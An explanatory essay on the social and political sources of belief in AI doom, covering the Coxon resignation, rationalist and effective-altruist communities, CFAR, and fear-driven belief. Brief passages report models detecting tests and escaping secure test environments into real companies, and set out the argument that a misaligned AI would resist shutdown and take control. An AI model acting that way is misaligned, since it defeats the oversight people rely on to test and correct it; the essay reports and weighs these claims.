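# Social and Political Sources of Belief in AI Doom, and How to Weigh Them

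## What does it mean to explain belief in AI doom by its social sources?

"AI doom" is an informal term for advanced artificial intelligence killing humanity or permanently taking away its control over its future. People who think about this danger professionally call it an existential catastrophe, and they often summarize their opinion as p(doom), the probability they put on AI causing one. A sociological explanation of the belief examines the believers rather than the technology, including who their friends are, who funds them, and what frightens them. Critics often treat such an explanation as a reason to give the warning less weight, which can be called a sociological discount.

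Nearly every explanation of this kind involves two communities, the rationalists and the effective altruists. The rationalist community grew from 2006 around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, whose writers wanted to reason with fewer mistakes and took up the dangers of AI early. It is centred in Berkeley, California. Aaronson's *Book Review* calls a book by the British journalist Tom Chivers the first book-length study of the community. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to do the most good. Many of its members give great weight to the distant future and so see extinction as the worst outcome. EA donors are a main source of money for work on AI risk. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

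### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and explained why in a post on X. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were racing towards AI that improves itself and were "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that he thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it well but continued because they expected any rival to be less careful. Coxon also wrote that people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade, and that executives who softened this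 for the press admitted their fear in private. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the labs' safety work too weak for the pressure around it, but never called it fake. He also did not think private companies should make such a decision alone.

Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and staff there must stay six before their shares vest (become theirs to keep). He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. That answers the suspicion that he was talking up his Anthropic stock before the company's flotation, but he still holds equity in OpenAI. If frightening talk inflates the price of AI companies, as some critics believe, OpenAI's price should rise too.

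The post was hard to dismiss because colleagues who stayed agreed with it. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the research on making AI systems pursue what people intend. He replied that Coxon was correct, that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, and that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also carried a statement by Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI models. Marks, speaking for himself, wrote that concern rises with seniority. So two people who still work there support Coxon's claim about what lab staff believe, though this doesn't settle whether the staff are right.

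People more senior than Coxon had already given much the same warning at least four times since 2023, according to Fortune (2026). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both signed a statement in 2023 calling the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", according to Time. Coxon's post differed in its reach. It drew more than 100 million views within about a day, and dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action.

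### Replies aimed at the messenger

Many who doubted the warning responded with claims about Coxon and his allies. Elon Musk, who owns a leading AI company, wrote of the "groundwork for this psy op (for lack of a better term)" and described Coxon's post as the match that lit the fire. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) traces the remark to an exchange with a researcher named Parker Thayer. Thayer had looked at which accounts shared the post in its first minutes, when sharing most affects how far a post spreads on X, and had found people already known for predicting AI-caused extinction. He connected them to overlapping funders, including Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype founder Jaan Tallinn partly funds. Moskovitz and Tallinn have both invested in Anthropic. Thayer also found it suspicious that the post came so close to the introduction of a radical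 AI bill.

The funding links show who is connected to whom. The pattern of early sharing is much weaker evidence of a connection, because people who already fear AI would be the first to share such a post even if nobody had organised them.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, and the journalism professor Jeff Jarvis pointed to effective altruism. Roytburg (2025) had already reported Sacks's view that public distrust of AI came from a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a shadow network of effective altruists. The software engineer Ian Duncan (2026) defended explaining the belief by its social sources most explicitly. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, he argued that to judge how grave the warning is, "we need to understand the people who are making it", and then described the rationalist community's rituals, scandals and patrons.

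Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, applied the same method to the critics. Johnston, who sympathises with AI safety groups, used keyword searches and AI tools to collect over 10,000 posts from X. Johnston then identified dozens of accounts promoting the hostile story about Coxon and his allies, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including the claim that effective altruism is a "doomer cult". All nine spiked just after the resignation. Many of the accounts had ties to the White House, to AI companies and their investors, or to political groups working on the industry's behalf. Others, including some very active ones, had no known ties. The collection is good evidence that some of the loudest sceptics had something to gain, but it cannot show what share of all sceptics did, because Johnston started from accounts that were already pushing the story.

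### What Goertzel documents and what he infers

The most detailed attempt to explain Coxon's warning by his past is Ben Goertzel's *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), published on 15 September, a week after the resignation. Goertzel is an AI researcher with his own projects aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks. He writes that he more or less believed the public story, in which a programmer became alarmed by his own work, until his son looked into it. He describes Coxon as a "long-time AGI doomer" who held his views before he entered a lab and deliberately chose when to leave.

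Some of this rests on checkable facts about Coxon's career. Goertzel says Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House in London, which calls itself a "college of political technology" and has reportedly received money from two EA funds. He says Coxon also received $20,159 in 2022 from a scholarship programme for work on the long-term future. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, funded the programme. The evidence for the scholarship is second-hand, from the Capital Research Center's reading of the foundation's filings. Goertzel himself calls the exact sum "online gossip", since the records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public. The evidence about Coxon's plans is stronger, because Coxon himself told Time that the AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, inspires him and that he hopes to do work "in that vein".

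The rest is conjecture, some of it reasonable. 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation, has long advised people to join AI labs to change them from within, and Goertzel infers that Coxon did so for that reason. But many mathematicians take jobs at AI labs without such advice, and the advice alone doesn't establish why Coxon did. Goertzel also claims, with a joking "probably", that Coxon timed his exit for effect. Coxon resigned two months before vesting, which is consistent with either a planned date or being unable to bear waiting any longer.

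There is slightly more evidence for the charge of an organised media campaign. The Daily Wire notes that the Wall Street Journal ran an exclusive about the resignation the same evening, which suggests somebody had spoken to the paper beforehand. Later that month, Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said that a public relations firm with many AI safety clients was booking Coxon's interviews, although he had denied working with third parties. If the sources are right, Coxon had professional help with publicity and his denial was misleading. But a person can hire a publicist to promote a sincere belief, and Goertzel thinks Coxon's is "heartfelt".

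Coxon probably knew EA ideas about AI before he trained large models, but the evidence doesn't show how worried he was in 2021 or 2022. He told Axios that his breaking point was the difficulty of monitoring ever better models, combined with the pressure to win. An early worry wouldn't contradict this, because he was explaining why he quit, and a person can quit over a fear he has had for years.

### Why he believes it, whether he is justified, and whether it is true

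Goertzel's essay explains why Coxon believes in AI doom. Whether Coxon is justified is a separate question, which depends on whether his reasons and evidence support the belief as strongly as he holds it. Whether AI will kill everyone is a third question, and the answer depends on what companies build and how the systems behave, not on Coxon's scholarships.

In ordinary life, people often hold true beliefs for bad reasons or false beliefs for good ones. A man who thinks his house has dry rot because a fortune-teller told him so has no good reason to think it, but the beams may still be rotten. If a surveyor tests the beams with a meter that has a hidden fault, she may be wrong to call them sound even though she has good reason to.

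If Goertzel has the whole biography right and Coxon picked up the fear in EA circles, Coxon may still have spent three years testing it against what he saw in the labs, and he could be well justified by now. Or he may have seen everything there through what Goertzel calls "the EA/doomer lens", so that those years added almost nothing to his justification. The dates of his fellowship and scholarship fit both accounts equally well. To tell which is right, we would need to know whether anything he could have seen at OpenAI or Anthropic would have made him less afraid, and nobody who replied to Coxon looked into that.

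The Daily Wire distinguished the motives behind the concerns from their merit more clearly than most. Its commentary said the affair was unquestionably "an op," but argued that the concerns deserve to be taken seriously even if the people raising them have poor motives.

Some of the replies about Coxon may still have been relevant. Axios, which urged its readers to take the insiders seriously, also conceded that warnings this vague are "impossible to validate or appraise". Readers who cannot check a claim have to rely on the speaker's word, so it matters a good deal who the speaker is and how he came to his opinion. This matters much less when readers can examine the steps of an argument for themselves.

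### The argument for doom and the main objection to it

The argument for AI doom starts with the fact that several companies are trying to build systems that outdo people at almost all intellectual work, including improving AI. Engineers don't write the goals of such a system into it directly. Training rewards behaviour that looks right, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour during training. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that high intelligence can go with nearly any goal, so greater intelligence would not by itself make a system benign. His idea of instrumental convergence is that most goals, if a system pursues them hard enough, give it reason to gather resources and to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can achieve little once it is off. A system more capable than its makers, with a somewhat different goal, would then have both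 a reason to take control and the means. Tests may not catch the problem in time. Coxon told Axios that models can now detect when people are testing them. Nolan quotes Marks as saying that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Marks also pointed to models from more than one developer that had hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real companies without being asked.

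The main objection is that this argument infers what these systems will want from what a mind could want. Orthogonality, if true, shows that a brilliant machine with terrible goals is possible, but not that training on human writing and human feedback tends to produce one. Goertzel, in a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, called the thesis "dishonest" and likened alignment to good parenting. According to Nolan, executives at OpenAI and Anthropic say that more powerful models also seem better at following users' intentions most of the time, and they hope such models will help make their successors safe. Sceptics can also point to earlier alarms. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, remembers hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. Believers in the danger reply that good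 conduct from a model that can recognise a test is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and the executives themselves concede that when a stronger model does go wrong, the consequences can be worse. Much of the disagreement is over whether the good behaviour of today's models would carry over to systems that people can no longer check.

### How far apart the estimates are

Someone can find every step of the argument plausible and still expect humanity to survive, so "doomer" is a poor description of what a person thinks. The estimates below differ in size, in the outcome they refer to, and in the period they cover. The last row comes from Duncan and the rest from Nolan.

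| Who | When | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical machine-learning researcher in the AI Impacts survey | 2022 | Extinction or something similarly severe | Open | 5% |
| The same survey, with a question about humans losing control of advanced AI | 2022 | Extinction or something similarly severe | Open | 10% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Above 10% |
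| Raymond Arnold, rationalist organiser | 2025 | AI catastrophe | Open | Above 50% |

The most pessimistic writers go above 95%. The survey predates ChatGPT, so its respondents were not reacting to the systems that alarm Hubinger. They also came from the broader machine learning field rather than from the rationalist or EA communities. Hubinger's figure is similar to theirs but more alarming, because it covers only ten years and includes only outcomes in which everyone dies.

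Odds show the distance between the camps better than percentages do. Someone at 10% thinks survival is nine times as likely as doom, while someone at 95% thinks doom is nineteen times as likely as survival. To move from 10% to 95%, a reasonable person would need evidence that is 171 times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. If a reader decides that living in a like-minded community has doubled the odds its members give to doom, and halves those odds to compensate, an estimate of 95% falls to about 90%. An estimate of 10% falls to about 5%, which was already the typical researcher's estimate in the 2022 survey.

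## How did the community behind these views form, and how do its norms shape belief?

Living among like-minded people may raise someone's estimate of doom, depending on who those people are, how they came together, and what happens to a member who disagrees. The community's growth is well documented, but how far it changes its members' minds is much harder to establish, and most of the evidence comes from current or former members.

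### From a mailing list to a funded field

In the 1990s a group of technology enthusiasts who called themselves extropians discussed life extension, space settlement and superhuman machines on an email list. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, joined them as a teenager, and Nick Bostrom took part too. In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which at first aimed to build superhuman AI as quickly as possible. Within a few years he had decided that such a machine would be dangerous by default, and MIRI began working on how to make it safe.

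MIRI's early history counts against the view that social rewards produced the belief. Replying to the forecaster Nuño Sempere's sceptical 2023 essay, *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, a member of MIRI's communications staff wrote that MIRI grew up among techno-optimists, and that its first big donor, the investor Peter Thiel, stopped giving within a few years because he found it too gloomy. MIRI's staff have an obvious interest in telling the story this way. But if it is right, Yudkowsky came to his fear against the mood of his own circle, unlike people who arrived ten years later, when many around them already shared the fear.

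In 2006 Yudkowsky began writing the Sequences, a long series of blog posts about probability, bias and AI. LessWrong opened in 2009 as a forum for his readers. He also wrote a Harry Potter fan fiction whose hero reasons like a scientist. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many prominent safety researchers say his writing helped them decide to enter the field. In 2012 Anna Salamon and others founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught the community's methods at residential workshops. Salamon has since said that CFAR was aimed from the start at fairly small groups of people who might do the world a lot of good, for instance by contributing to AI safety.

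Effective altruists supplied most of the money. Since January 2024, Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million to groups "navigating transformative AI", according to Transformer. The crypto billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried launched a second large funder, the FTX Future Fund, in 2022, but it dissolved after his exchange went bankrupt that November. The community also got a campus when Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, turned a Berkeley hotel into a conference centre called Lighthaven.

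Members also moved into the institutions that build and oversee AI. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center, and later led safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. METR, a non-profit that tests the leading companies' models, began as a project of Christiano's centre and has hired from both the labs and EA funders. Émile Torres, who spent ten years in the wider movement and is now one of its harshest critics, traces the labs themselves to it. Torres told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that two of DeepMind's founders had long been part of these circles and started the company because of ideas about superintelligence they met there. If so, the same ideas led some people to warn about the technology, others to build it, and many, like Christiano, to do some of each.

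### Ahmed's study of the field

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, is the closest thing to a systematic study of this community. They asked which social, intellectual and organisational practices sustain it. They began in 2022 by looking at whom the FTX Future Fund was paying, then analysed four kinds of activity: forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

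Their main finding is that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", a network with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a campus group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, decides on a career in reducing AI risk, and takes a job at a company that builds language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers on the same forums. Each activity supplies the next with people or material, so the network can keep growing without anyone directing it.

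The study shows that this path exists and who has funded it, but not how following it affects anyone's beliefs. To show that, Ahmed and her colleagues would have had to ask the same people for their estimates before they joined and again some years later. Without both estimates, they can't distinguish a student who was already frightened at eighteen from one who became frightened along the way.

The paper also has an insularity problem. It came out in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. The editors told Hendrix that they had gathered papers that were struggling to get published elsewhere, and that the contributors had reviewed one another's work. They did this because earlier reviewers had objected to any talk of power. But critics of AI safety complain about much the same arrangement when safety researchers use it.

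Since 2022, AI safety has also expanded to include technical governance and the safety engineering of whole systems, partly in response to critics who had called the field ideologically uniform (*Studying People to Study AI*, 2026). As the field recruits more people from outside, its members' views can be explained less by the habits of one Berkeley community.

### Who joins and who leaves

Ahmed described the recruits in Overthink's podcast *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. Most had studied computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics, physics or philosophy, and they had read the same few books, chiefly by Bostrom and the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. She found most of her interviewees very earnest. Many seemed to want a place where they could discuss these ideas and have people take them seriously.

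People who find the ideas silly mostly never join. One of Sempere's fellow forecasters remarked that someone who puts the danger at one in a million won't spend years as the field's dissenter, because they have better things to do. This selection affects which arguments get written, and it means a survey of the community would find widespread worry even if its members had never influenced one another.

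Departures can have a similar effect. In a 2007 essay, *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, Yudkowsky suggested that some groups grow more fervent after a prophecy fails because the doubters leave first, so the remaining members are on average more devoted than before. He compared this to evaporation, in which the fastest molecules escape and the remaining liquid gets colder. If five people in a group put the chance of doom at 50% and five put it at 10%, their average is 30%. If three of the 10% people leave, the average rises to about 39%, though nobody has changed their mind. Those who stay also hear fewer objections, so their minds may change later.

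The departure of moderates could plausibly make a community more extreme, but the evidence that this has happened among people worried about AI is anecdotal. Demonstrating it would require a record of what members believed before they left, which the critics don't offer. Many people are also joining. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, and newcomers on that scale could easily outnumber the moderates who leave. In the community's most notorious case, the extremists left. The Zizians, a small group whose members have links to six violent deaths, cut themselves off from their former friends, which would have hardened their own views and slightly softened the average view of everyone else.

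### Status and the size of one's estimate

Sempere thinks people gain standing in the community by being more frightened than others, at least in the San Francisco Bay Area. He noticed that people who move there often raise their estimates of AI risk. He suspects that the movement's leaders there treat arguments for high risk and short timelines (expecting human-level AI soon) as the rational ones, which gives newcomers who want to seem rational a motive to find them convincing. He also recalls meeting someone at an EA social event who put the probability of doom by 2070 at 96% and had done badly on a test of whether their stated probabilities matched how often they were right.

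The MIRI staffer described the incentives differently. By 2023, on this account, the comfortable position within EA was a middling probability of doom, high enough to count as taking AI seriously but lower than MIRI's. Some groups of friends would think a person stupid for going below 90%, and others would think the same of anyone who worried at all. Among machine-learning researchers, even 10% could sound crazy. If that is right, the social pressure on a member's estimate depends on which groups the member spends time with, and it doesn't always push the estimate upwards.

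An employee of 80,000 Hours, writing in a personal capacity, found the pessimists' arguments fairly persuasive but lowered the resulting estimate to about 5% for reasons like Sempere's. The employee added that if outsiders routinely discount what insiders say, insiders who want to persuade them have a reason to make more extreme claims. Another commenter agreed that this incentive could exist but hadn't seen anyone act on it.

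All of this is people's impressions of their own social lives. Nobody in the exchange had compared what members say in public with what they would say anonymously, which would be a fairly easy check. There is firmer testimony that the community gives status for *working* on AI. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, interviewed members of the community's most troubled groups for *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), published in the magazine *Asterisk*. In the article, Brennan felt the need to ask fellow rationalists not to treat people as uncool, or their lives as pointless, because they can't get a job in AI safety.

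### Jargon, votes and missing reviewers

LessWrong readers vote on posts and comments, and votes count for more when they come from users whose own contributions have been well received. Newcomers therefore start with less say over what others see than users whom existing readers already like. Since 2022, readers have been able to vote separately on whether a comment is good and whether they agree with it, which should make it easier to reward an objection they think is wrong. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot, admits people who have gained "significant trust" from existing members, and its moderators say that working on alignment for a living isn't enough to get in.

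Sempere gives an example of how shared vocabulary can end an argument early. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had estimated the risk by multiplying the probabilities of steps that must all occur, which tends to give a fairly low number. Nate Soares of MIRI replied that disaster could come by many routes, so the method is biased towards low answers. Sempere was not much persuaded and thought it sensible to give each view some weight, but he felt pressure in his circle to regard multi-step reasoning as something Soares had "debunked". Even the MIRI staffer, who agreed with Soares, thought that word too strong. This is one man's recollection, but it suggests that as people repeat an argument, they can become more certain of it than the evidence warrants. The critic Sheon Han made a broader complaint in *Asterisk*. *Asterisk Mag 08 Communities*, a summary of that issue, reports his view that the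 rationalist blogs risk stagnation through insular jargon and repetition.

Much of the field's work also doesn't go through outside reviewers, who might ask what its terms mean. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor now at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. The reasons he heard were that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy. There is a respectable reason to hurry. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even a fast conference takes about three months, which is a long time in AI.

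A small count of papers supports the worry that claims are not independently checked. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine openly discussed their own limitations. Ten papers coded by one person is very little evidence, and on Navaie's own figures the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. The sample also covers alignment research in general, including work by people with no connection to the rationalists.

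### Jobs, homes, friends and the Solstice

Transformer observes that a safety researcher in the Bay Area almost certainly has close friends, colleagues and lovers in the same office or at a leading AI company. Some live with, date and talk online only to people in the community. Part of the reason is convenience. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, explained that friends don't need the vetting that strangers do. Academics also marry each other and hire acquaintances, but a physicist who loses faith in a theory doesn't usually have to move out of their home. A safety researcher who stops believing in the danger may have to find a new job, home and circle of friends in the same year, which is a strong reason not to look too hard for flaws in the argument.

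It is unclear how often this holds a belief in place. Ahmed kept meeting people in EA clothing who told her they didn't agree with all the ideas and just liked the community. This counts in the community's favour, since it means people can belong without believing everything, but it may also mean that some doubters keep quiet because they like the company. Surveys and experiments on peer influence are a better guide here than anecdotes.

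The community's closeness is most visible at the Secular Solstice, a winter ceremony that the organiser Raymond Arnold first held in 2011 for 19 friends in a New York apartment. On 6 December 2025 nearly 500 people filled a Berkeley music hall for it, including researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and MIRI. Royster's *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists Grapple with AI Doomsday* describes a live band, a choir of 28, and chandeliers that dimmed further with each sombre song or speech. At the darkest point Arnold sat on the edge of the stage and whispered, "I don't think we're gonna make it." The lights then came back up as the songs grew more defiant. Yudkowsky, speaking from the audience, told people that "going insane because the world is ending is a skill issue".

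Duncan describes the same evening as a religious service, with fellowship, ritual and a shared story about death. The comparison is fair, and some participants would accept it. Arnold has called his role that of a "village priest". It is less clear that the ceremony makes anyone believe in doom, because the people in the hall had chosen to come, some from as far as Paris and Berlin, and no one asked for their estimates before and after. The evening may affect the judgement of people who are already afraid, but that would have more to do with fear than with ritual. Anna Tchetchetkine, a director of the choir who works in policy at Google, told Royster, "I am not as doomy as Ray". In Arnold's feedback data, a small minority felt annoyed or alienated, and plenty of others found it moving. Arnold doesn't want AI pessimism to become the regular theme, because he doesn't think that would be healthy.

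### What former insiders say about CFAR and ESPR

CFAR's workshops took people away from home for several days and taught them techniques for thinking and for solving personal problems. The European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR) does something similar for mathematically gifted students. It had received $510,000 from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's page on the program.

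Sempere took part in ESPR and disliked what he saw. He thinks taking people out of their normal lives makes them more pliable and more open to strange new ideas, and that this works equally well whether the ideas are right or wrong. If he is right, a student's worry about AI after attending is not evidence about AI. He also quoted a CFAR co-founder who had left the organization and said it "always fetishized the end of the world". According to the co-founder, a partly hidden purpose of the workshops was to make people afraid of AI in a particular way and perhaps recruit them to projects like MIRI's. The co-founder said the staff sometimes asked whether the workshops were worth running, but the question never affected CFAR's strategy.

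Others who were there remember it differently. The MIRI staffer attended workshops in 2013 and 2018 and thought neither was dishonest, but called the co-founder's story a realistic account of how such a place could go wrong. Leah, who taught at CFAR for a year, said some colleagues were clearly there because they saw it as their best contribution to reducing existential risk. That wasn't her reason, and she used to tell people that she taught "defensive driving for your brain". So CFAR did aim to produce AI safety researchers, but not everyone on the staff shared that aim.

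The argument resumed in 2025, when CFAR returned after about five years of near-inactivity. *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* announced two pilot workshops and a new name, "A Center for Applied Rationality", chosen so that CFAR wouldn't look like the one official source. In the discussion, a former staff member wrote that several people from the old team had often had agendas of their own that they didn't make explicit to participants. One of the organisers disagreed, saying they had felt a duty of care and had generally told a participant when an interest in AI recruiting was relevant. Salamon wrote that she had spent much time since 2020 discussing her past errors at CFAR and the harm they may have done. Both sides could be sincere, because a teacher who mentions her interest in AI once may feel she has been open even if a tired participant didn't notice.

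A stronger reply from ESPR's organisers is that the camp changed. Sempere added to his essay that, according to an instructor, ESPR separated from CFAR after 2019 and had been trying to reduce the problems he described. Some staff had resisted earlier. *Unofficial ESPR Post-mortem* is by a staff member who wanted more rationality and effective altruism in the programme than most colleagues did. The colleagues pushed back, the camp moved away from being CFAR for clever teenagers, and the writer came to agree with many of their concerns. Two guest speakers still came to talk about effective altruism and existential risk.

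All this is testimony from perhaps a dozen people about events several years old. It is decent evidence that some staff wanted to persuade participants to worry about AI, but poor evidence of how many they converted, since people who apply to a rationality workshop have probably been reading LessWrong already. Sempere lowered his own estimate because of what he had seen at the camp, but said he didn't necessarily expect that to carry over to other people.

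### Why some groups turned abusive

Brennan interviewed ten people connected to the community's dysfunctional groups, chiefly Black Lotus, Leverage Research and the Zizians. Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival whose leader taught that everyone acts from hidden selfish motives. Leverage Research was an institute that sought a complete theory of psychology, and some of its members came to believe that demons could pass between minds. Most of the interviewees insisted that in their case the beliefs did the damage, whereas academics who study such groups often blame isolation or lack of sleep and treat the doctrine as incidental. Rationalists admire people who take an idea seriously, following it to its consequences and acting on them, which is dangerous when the idea is wrong.

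Isolation made the wrong ideas harder to notice. When a follower objected to something the leader of Black Lotus had done, the leader would ask several others what they thought and send whichever one agreed with him to talk to the objector. At Leverage, nobody planned the isolation. Researchers lived together to save money and dated each other, and the institute handled their meals, therapy and mail, until some had hardly any contact with outsiders. Its research groups also kept their work secret from one another, so the saner groups couldn't correct the rest.

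Brennan's most useful question was what people did all day. Members of the bad groups remembered ten-hour conversations about one another's motives, such as what it meant that somebody had eaten the last chip. People from groups that turned out well, such as the early rationalist group house Benton House, remembered learning to drive and getting a first programming job. Groups with a task that could visibly fail tended to stay sane. Brennan counts CFAR among the better cases, partly because it tested new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped those that didn't seem to help. However, CFAR also let the leader of Black Lotus assist at ESPR, a youth programme. It later said that ignoring his manipulative behaviour when choosing staff had been an obvious error, though it did not believe that any student had come to harm.

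In Brennan's account, belief in AI doom mostly came before involvement in these groups, so people who cite the groups as a reason to doubt warnings about AI usually have the causation backwards. Almost any sacrifice for the cause looks reasonable to someone who thinks humanity is about to die, and a believer who lacks the skills for a safety job may join whichever group claims to be helping. The interviews therefore show that fear of extinction can make people easy to exploit. They provide very little evidence on whether the groups caused that fear, and none on whether it is correct.

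They also can't show that rationalists produce more of these groups than other people do. Brennan had no comparison group, and the interviewees included exes and the father of a friend of Brennan's child. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else and just fail in more interesting ways. Brennan allows that this is possible and describes the wider community as remarkably functional.

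### How the community defends itself

The community's defenders can fairly say that much of the evidence against it comes from inside. Brennan is a rationalist. Transformer disclosed in its article on insularity that it gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Sempere posted his essay on the EA Forum expecting many hostile replies, but later reported that they never came, and the top comments thanked him. A sect that punished doubt wouldn't behave like this. It is hard to tell whether the criticism changes anything, though ESPR's reforms suggest that it sometimes does.

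Yudkowsky had also warned of the danger as early as 2007. *Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult* argued that any group with an unusual goal, however good, will drift towards cultish behaviour unless its members constantly resist. *Cultish Countercultishness*, from the same year, added that worrying too much about looking like a cult also distorts judgement. By Brennan's account, he has mostly lived up to this by staying out of community-building, surrounding himself with people who disagree with him, and discouraging isolation. But the members of Leverage and the Zizians came out of a community whose founding text, the Sequences, included both essays. Several of Brennan's interviewees thought the Sequences themselves were raw material for a cult, because they seem to promise readers a place in the small elite that will shape the future.

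The other defence is that members disagree. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked them the same broad questions and told them to answer from their own picture of the world, without deferring to others. Many gave the standard view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer found more opposition to it than expected, and the field was more divided on important questions than an outsider might infer. The sample is small, and the instruction not to defer probably brought out differences that ordinary conversation hides, but these experts had not all learned the same set of answers.

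Readers of Sempere's essay noticed that the disagreement has limits. One pointed out that even Sempere, a sceptic, put doom at around 10%, so people were disagreeing about how serious the danger was, when nearly everyone involved thought it serious. Another asked why so many people settle on 5%. With uncertainty this large, the commenter would have expected some estimates of one in a thousand or one in a million, but hardly ever saw any.

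## What does fear do to judgement about AI risk?

Some people may expect AI to cause a catastrophe because they were already frightened. In this explanation, their distress begins elsewhere in their lives and then becomes focused on AI. The explanation doesn't depend on the influence of friends, funders or ceremonies, so it could apply to someone who reads about AI alone.

### "Here's the exit"

The most detailed version comes from Michael "Valentine" Smith, who co-founded CFAR and taught there but mostly left the rationalist scene in late 2018. Four years later he posted "Here's the exit" on LessWrong, an essay for readers who were terrified of AI and couldn't stop thinking about it. He wrote that he had been one of them in 2015 and 2016, until he more or less broke down.

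In Smith's account, a person carries some pain that they can't bear to feel. Thinking hard about the end of the world distracts them from it and gives them a respectable explanation for the alarm in their body. But the thinking never reaches the source of the pain, so the relief wears off and they start again. Smith calls this an addiction to intense thought. He thinks LessWrong sustains it because members alarm one another, and because the fear is thrilling as well as awful. When he was caught up in it himself, even the way CFAR dealt with garbage at its workshops seemed to affect whether humanity would survive.

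Smith allowed that the arguments for AI risk might be perfectly correct. But he wrote that people whose bodies are in emergency mode over a danger that nothing they do in the next few minutes could change are not perceiving reality accurately, and that acting from that state makes things worse. He recommended noticing the fear in the body, a little at a time, rather than reasoning about AI.

Several readers recognised themselves or their friends in Smith's account. One wished they had read it in 2018, when they were "spiraling really badly". Another said two friends' dread about the environment looked like ordinary anxiety in disguise. A third had worried about nuclear war and environmental collapse long before AI seemed worth taking seriously, and concluded after a decade or two that the root was fear of their own death. The last two comments support Smith better than the first because they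 show what his account predicts, that the same kind of fear attaches to whichever disaster is available.

### Objections from readers who weren't afraid

Other readers said they believed in the danger without feeling this way. One wrote that Smith's description didn't fit "even a little", but that AI was still likely to wipe out humanity. Another would much rather have spent their life building new things than preventing a disaster, and was disappointed that reality didn't allow it. A third worried about being too calm. They had pictured the doom to check whether they really believed in it, and felt a meditative sadness instead of panic.

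If these people describe themselves accurately, fear isn't necessary for the belief. Smith had already argued that people don't notice this fear because their minds hide it. He also wrote that a reader's need to hear about the real AI problem was itself a product of the addiction. This drew the complaint that his diagnosis would fit any cause, and one critic applied it to being a Red Sox fan. If both agreement and disagreement count as symptoms, no one's response can show that the theory is wrong, a weakness it shares with many explanations of other people's beliefs. Another critic thought it very plausible that some people feel strongly about AI because of pain that has nothing to do with AI, and that there are ways to find out whether you are one of them. This narrower claim avoids the problem.

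Richard Ngo, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, accepted part of the argument. He agreed that deep fear often leads to bad decisions, that many rationalists live in emergency mode, and that attention to the body helps. But he rejected the choice between leaving the game and playing on, or between being sober and being drunk. He expected that almost all the good work in history came from people who were only partway through sorting themselves out. Smith replied that he wasn't asking anyone to heal completely first, but he saw "basically no point" in someone working on AI risk before they had dissolved this particular pattern or could at least notice it happening.

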